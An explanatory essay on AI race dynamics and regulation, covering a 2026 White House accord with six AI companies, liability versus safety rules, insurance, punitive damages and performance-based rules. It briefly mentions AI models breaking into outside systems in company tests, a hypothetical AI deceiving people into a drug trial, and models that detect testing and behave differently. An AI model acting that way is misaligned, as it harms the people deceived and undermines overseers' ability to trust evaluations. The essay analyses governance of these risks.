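US President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises the four layers of control in the Accord's two-page text. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and must make sure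 problems are fixed. The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company can make its models more capable. In Gan's model, requiring more safety work without limiting speed does little to slow the race. The audits could still make the race safer by giving companies, and perhaps their customers, better information about precautions. How much the information improves depends on the auditors. The Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can look for a lenient auditor. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might prevent this.

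CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

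| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has started, OpenAI has promised to follow | Hidden action | Who chooses and pays the evaluators |
| Antitrust waiver | Requested | The coordination trap | Whether companies would use it to limit competition |
| White House Accord | Signed, first deadlines set | Hidden action, for named dangers | Speed, and how strict the audits are |
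| Speed limit in law | Proposed | Competition | Developers in other countries |

### Developers outside the agreement

All six signatories are American. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want the United States to keep restricting exports to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. This is nearly the opposite of the bargain Stafford and Trager studied, in which the leader shares technology in return for the rival's restraint. Amodei's second essay also welcomes a smaller step, American efforts to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn about the other's accidents, but it wouldn't give either a reason to slow down.

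Outsiders also limit how much time a pact can gain. Suppose they are six months behind and continue at full speed while the members of the pact halve theirs. After a year the members have made six months' progress and the outsiders twelve, so the two groups are level. In general, members can't gain more time than their lead without being overtaken. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind to allow pacing, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The outsiders might also slow down if they depend on copying the leaders, which would give the members more time.

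### What each view expected

People who blame shared causes for most catastrophic risk would have expected safety promises to depend on what rivals do, and similar failures to occur at several companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems. Those failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the companies use similar methods and could make the same mistakes without any rivalry. Stronger evidence would be a company citing a competitor's release when it dropped a safeguard, or releasing a model after its own auditor had advised against it. OpenAI came close to the second when it paused work on its Astra model after the Hugging Face incident but later released it despite outside testers' doubts. The shared-causes view would lose support if several companies slowed down by many months without a law and didn't speed up when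 a rival overtook them.

Events so far fit the case for tackling specific dangers fairly well. Seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, six companies and a president who opposed a slowdown had agreed on checks for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. They still have not agreed on how fast AI should advance. The targeted approach would be a success if break-ins by AI models became rare once the auditors started work, even though the models kept improving quickly. If the next serious incident is of a kind that no auditor was looking for, the argument that new dangers keep replacing old ones would be much stronger.

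Those who trust competition can point out that customers and smaller firms quickly challenged a plan that might have suited the leading companies. Within hours, OpenAI also copied Anthropic's promise of evaluators. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit. He also thinks that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", so getting companies to compete towards it doesn't justify a faster race to superintelligence. The case for competition would be stronger if customers left companies after bad audits, and weaker if companies switched to more lenient auditors.

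The deadlines in December and January will test whether companies can hire auditors and write standards, which requires little sacrifice. A harder test would come if one developer released a clearly stronger model while its rivals were still waiting for their audits. Each rival would then have to decide whether to keep waiting while its customers left.

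## Rules on competition, rules on precautions and penalties for harm

With any dangerous technology, governments can change what rivals gain by racing, require precautions such as testing, licensing or containment against a particular danger, or make companies pay for harm after it happens. In AI, Amodei's proposed speed limit would act on the competition between companies, while the White House Accord acts mostly on named dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

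These approaches overlap a little. A compulsory night watch on the five firms' chemical site is a precaution against fire, but it also stops any firm from winning orders by going without one.

### Changing what rivals gain

A government can act on competition by limiting every rival's speed, by splitting the prize among them or shrinking it, or by sending inspectors whose reports let rivals trust each other.

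A limit on competition needs a number that inspectors can check, and a badly chosen number can make the race worse. Regulators used to protect halibut off Alaska by capping the total catch and closing the season once the fleet reached the cap. Each boat kept whatever it caught before the closure, so owners bought more gear and went out in dangerous weather. By the early 1990s the season had shrunk to a few openings of about a day each. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a fixed share of the total catch. Faster rivals could no longer reduce an owner's share, and the season lengthened to about eight months. A cap on AI companies' computing power might likewise leave them racing to get more out of the same chips.

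Requiring the winner of a race to share the prize can protect precautions that regulators don't know about. Suppose two firms with equal chances compete for a prize of 100. Skipping a precaution raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of 10, but exposes the firm itself to an expected loss of 6. Both firms therefore skip it, and their chances remain equal. Now suppose the winner has to license its discovery on terms that leave it with 75 and the loser with 25. Winning is then worth only 50 more than losing, so the expected gain from skipping falls to 5 and both firms keep the precaution. The main drawback of such a rule is that it also halves their incentive to win through useful work.

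Rules on competition are easy to write badly. A duty to "develop responsibly" gives an inspector nothing to measure. Officials often ask established firms what the limit should be, because those firms know the industry best, but the firms may suggest one that hurts newcomers. Under Alaska's halibut rules, existing boat owners received free shares in proportion to their past catches, while newcomers had to buy theirs. Firms can also use talks about a safe pace to hide collusion, as critics of the AI companies' plan have warned. A government can reduce these risks by setting the limit itself and letting it expire unless lawmakers renew it.

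Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that only a change in the structure of competition can work where many independent actors are in a prisoner's dilemma and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan thinks AI development meets these conditions. The paper's main example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons.

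But two armies already fighting are close to the worst case for restraint. Dasdan also assumes that cheating is always advantageous, which leaves out stag hunts, where reassurance can be enough to bring about cooperation. Dasdan sees severe obstacles to changing the structure of competition too, so a government can learn little from the argument about what to try.

### Rules before an accident or payment after it

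In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether safety rules or liability works better.

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Someone felling a tree in a garden knows far more than any official about the chance of hitting the neighbour's garage. Liability leaves the decision to that person. Officials may know more about whether a chemical causes cancer, which favours a rule.
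- **Ability to pay.** A hotel fire or a burst dam can do more damage than its owner can pay for. Liability then gives the owner too little reason to be careful.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** A patient with lung cancer may not know whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Victims also rarely sue if the harm appears decades later or costs each of them only a little.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. This usually favours liability.

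A mathematical companion to that paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the first three factors interact. In its example, many people could each cause an accident doing between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each person knows how much harm they might do, but the regulator knows only the range. Every $10 spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%.

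Ideally, the least dangerous people would spend about $69 on precautions and the most dangerous about $92. A regulator who can't tell them apart has to set one standard for everyone, and the best one is $86.12. This makes the less dangerous people spend too much and the more dangerous too little. Liability lets spending vary with the danger, but people spend too little if they might escape a lawsuit or can't pay in full for the harm they cause.

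| Each person's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining the rule with liability works better than using either alone. The standard can be lower than $86.12 because most people spend more than it requires for fear of a lawsuit. In the bottom row, nobody spends more than the standard, so liability adds nothing to the rule, even though people there could pay for more than half of the worst accident. Shavell finds that a rule has a further advantage if people underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

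For most potential catastrophes, there is a strong case for safety rules over penalties after the harm, because whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued. Inspectors also cost very little compared with the possible harm. The difficulty is that an AI company or a virus laboratory may understand its own work much better than any official does.

Liability also depends on courts deciding cases correctly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that unpredictable verdicts can discourage firms from doing useful things. It can then be worth finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards accordingly.

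### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a firm with assets of $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm in the coming year. A precaution costing $100 million would remove the danger. It would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, ten times its cost. But the firm can't pay more than it owns, so the precaution saves it only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, in expected damages. The firm does better by skipping it. Its expected damages would still be $10 million if the possible harm rose to $1 trillion.

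The firm would take the precaution if it had to pay for $10 billion of the harm, because 1% of that is $100 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed two ways to make AI companies pay for more harm than their assets could cover.

One is compulsory insurance. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests that the required cover should grow with the dangerous capabilities of a company's models. A company that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself couldn't release its system. In the example, an insurer selling $20 billion of cover would need to charge the firm at least $200 million if it skipped the precaution but almost nothing if it didn't, so the firm would take the precaution.

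This works only if the insurer can check the precaution and has the money to pay. An insurer with $5 billion that sells $20 billion of cover has the same problem as the firm, because it can lose at most $5 billion and so can afford to charge the firm too little.

Weil also proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, after near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000 in compensation. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while the company still existed and could afford to.

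American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award 200 times the victims' losses. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this. He would also hold AI companies strictly liable, making them pay for harm even if they had been careful, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already must. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by following standard practice, even if that practice was inadequate. In February 2026 he was still recommending strict liability, insurance and punitive damages together (Harvard College, 2026).

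Punitive damages deter a firm only if near misses are common enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, the damages probably wouldn't be enough to address the worst risks. The table applies both proposals to the firm with $1 billion, assuming the precaution also prevents the near misses.

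| Rule | Expected payments the precaution saves | Does the firm take it for $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 million | No |
| Ordinary liability, if victims sue half the time | $5 million | No |
| Insurance for $5 billion | $50 million | No |
| Insurance for $20 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| $1 billion in damages per near miss, 5 near misses per catastrophe | $60 million | No |
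| $1 billion in damages per near miss, 20 near misses per catastrophe | $210 million | Yes |

A firm might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose there are 20 near misses per catastrophe, and the firm can spend $20 million to stop its system from causing small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. It would then expect to pay $30 million, including $10 million for the catastrophe, which is much less than the real precaution would cost. Weil accepts in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might do this. He would therefore set damages according to how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, but it is hard to see how a jury would know how close that link is.

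Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If they put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2% in the drug trial, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how one system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer safety rules, although a rule that requires a cheap precaution needs only a rough estimate.

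After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Insurance doesn't solve this, because an insurer that will never have to pay for extinction has no reason to charge for the risk. The only costs that can influence a firm are those it bears beforehand, such as damages after a near miss, a tax on risky work or a fine for breaking a safety rule. Weil thinks such a tax would be difficult to apply to AI because nobody can readily measure how much each of a company's actions adds to the risk.

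Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, names several other problems that lawsuits can't solve. Companies can move to countries with weaker laws, and governments can exempt themselves. A company that publishes its methods may help its rivals catch up, which pressures the leaders to hurry. If one of the leaders then causes harm, its victims can't realistically sue the company that published. Liability therefore does little about the race. Even when Gan's companies counted all the danger they added, the prize for arriving first led them to take extra risks.

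### Methods, results or management

A government that chooses safety rules must also decide what they require. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe a method, such as installing a particular sprinkler. It can set a required result, such as a maximum amount of pollution, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records.

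| What the rule requires | Works best when | How a firm can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Firms are alike and technology changes slowly | Use the method only while an inspector is watching |
| A result | Officials can measure it cheaply and reliably | Do well on the test and worse afterwards |
| A management plan | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | Leave hidden or expensive hazards out of the plan |

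Equipment is easier to check than behaviour. An inspector who visits once a year can see whether a food factory has installed a refrigerator, but not whether workers clean the counters every day. Rules that prescribe methods can also discourage firms from looking for better ones.

Rules about results avoid that problem, but they depend heavily on the test used to measure those results. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met American pollution limits in the laboratory and exceeded them by up to 40 times on the road. Coglianese and Nash point out in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that truck engine makers had done much the same in the 1990s, with engines that switched to a mode that saved fuel but polluted more after a long stretch of highway driving. The extra pollution came to more than a million tons and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

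The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that the law already banned devices for defeating emissions tests. The ban wasn't enough without better checks. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested creates a similar problem, even if nobody designed it to cheat.

Past results are also a poor guide to rare disasters. For example, 75 years without a nuclear war reveal little about the yearly risk of one. Laboratories and chemical plants also differ too much for one prescribed method, so management plans are attractive for such dangers. The best evidence that these plans work comes from food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and record what they did. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth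 in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and nearly all of those 44 had failed to analyse their hazards fully. Yet salmonella became 10% to 60% less common in the department's samples, depending on the type of meat.

Even careless planning may therefore have helped. But the department introduced limits on salmonella itself at the same time, so the plans can't explain all of the improvement. The evidence from Massachusetts, which made firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, has a similar weakness. Toxic emissions there fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average.

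Enforcing the plans too strictly can discourage firms from looking for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of discovering a way to save $1 million if it studies its own processes. The firm will do the study if it costs less than $100,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a hazard the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the firm would expect to lose money even if the study were free, so it would choose not to do it. A regulator that requires firms to carry out their plans therefore also has to check how honestly they looked for hazards.

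Any of these rules can reduce one danger while increasing another. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes how American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Many adults also struggled to open the bottles, so they left them open, which made poisoning more likely. Early air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but put children and smaller adults at risk. In both cases regulators eventually corrected the test, because people kept using the products and the harm became visible. If a rule moved dangerous virus research from an inspected laboratory to a secret one, regulators might not get the chance to correct it.

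### Matching the rule to the problem

| What the rule acts on | Suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A close race with a large prize, where nobody can list all the dangers | Favours incumbents, hides collusion or is too vague to enforce |
| A named danger | A known and irreversible harm that inspectors can recognise early | Moves the risk elsewhere or misses a new danger |
| Damage already done | Frequent harms that victims can trace and firms can pay for | Comes too late for irreversible harm |

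Some writers object to weighing costs and benefits when survival is at stake. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the UN's disaster-risk office, argues that nobody should trade existential risks against other goals, and suggests precaution and fixed limits instead. With a fixed limit, officials don't have to put a price on extinction, but they still have to decide what chance of it is small enough to ignore, since nobody can prove that a new technology carries no such risk.

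It is much easier to deter a firm with a fine for breaking a safety rule than with damages after a catastrophe. The expected fine only has to exceed what the firm saves by breaking the rule, while damages would have to reflect the whole harm. If the firm with $1 billion saves $100 million by skipping its precaution and inspectors catch offenders a quarter of the time, a fine of $500 million is enough. The firm can afford to pay that amount, and the expected fine of $125 million is more than it saves.

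The same fine can be too small when firms are racing. Suppose skipping the precaution also raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and winning is worth $3 billion more than losing. That adds $300 million to the expected gain from skipping, for a total of $400 million. If the government shares out the prize so that winning is worth only $1 billion more, the total falls to $200 million.

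| Situation | Gain from skipping | Inspectors catch 25% (expected fine $125 million) | Inspectors catch 50% (expected fine $250 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | $100 million | Firm keeps the precaution | Firm keeps the precaution |
| Race for the full prize | $400 million | Firm skips it | Firm skips it |
| Race for the shared prize | $200 million | Firm skips it | Firm keeps the precaution |

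With these numbers, sharing the prize and doubling the inspectors' success rate are enough only when combined. This is a reason to combine rules on competition with rules on precautions when a race is intense. Without a race, the rule on competition would add cost and create opportunities for collusion but make no one safer. What the safety rule leaves unregulated also matters. In Gan's scenario, a quota for safety research did much less to prevent a catastrophe than a common rule on capability research.

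The rules also take different amounts of time to set up. A government can often require a known precaution within months, while an agreement between rival states on how fast to proceed may take years. In the meantime, liability can cover harms that no official thought of, provided the law doesn't automatically excuse firms that followed the rules.

Some rules work against each other when combined, however. Inspectors learn about weak barriers mainly from firms' own reports of near misses, and large damages for near misses would give firms a strong reason to stop reporting them. One solution is to let victims sue over any harm but keep confidential safety reports out of court. American law does something similar for transport accidents, where victims suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence.
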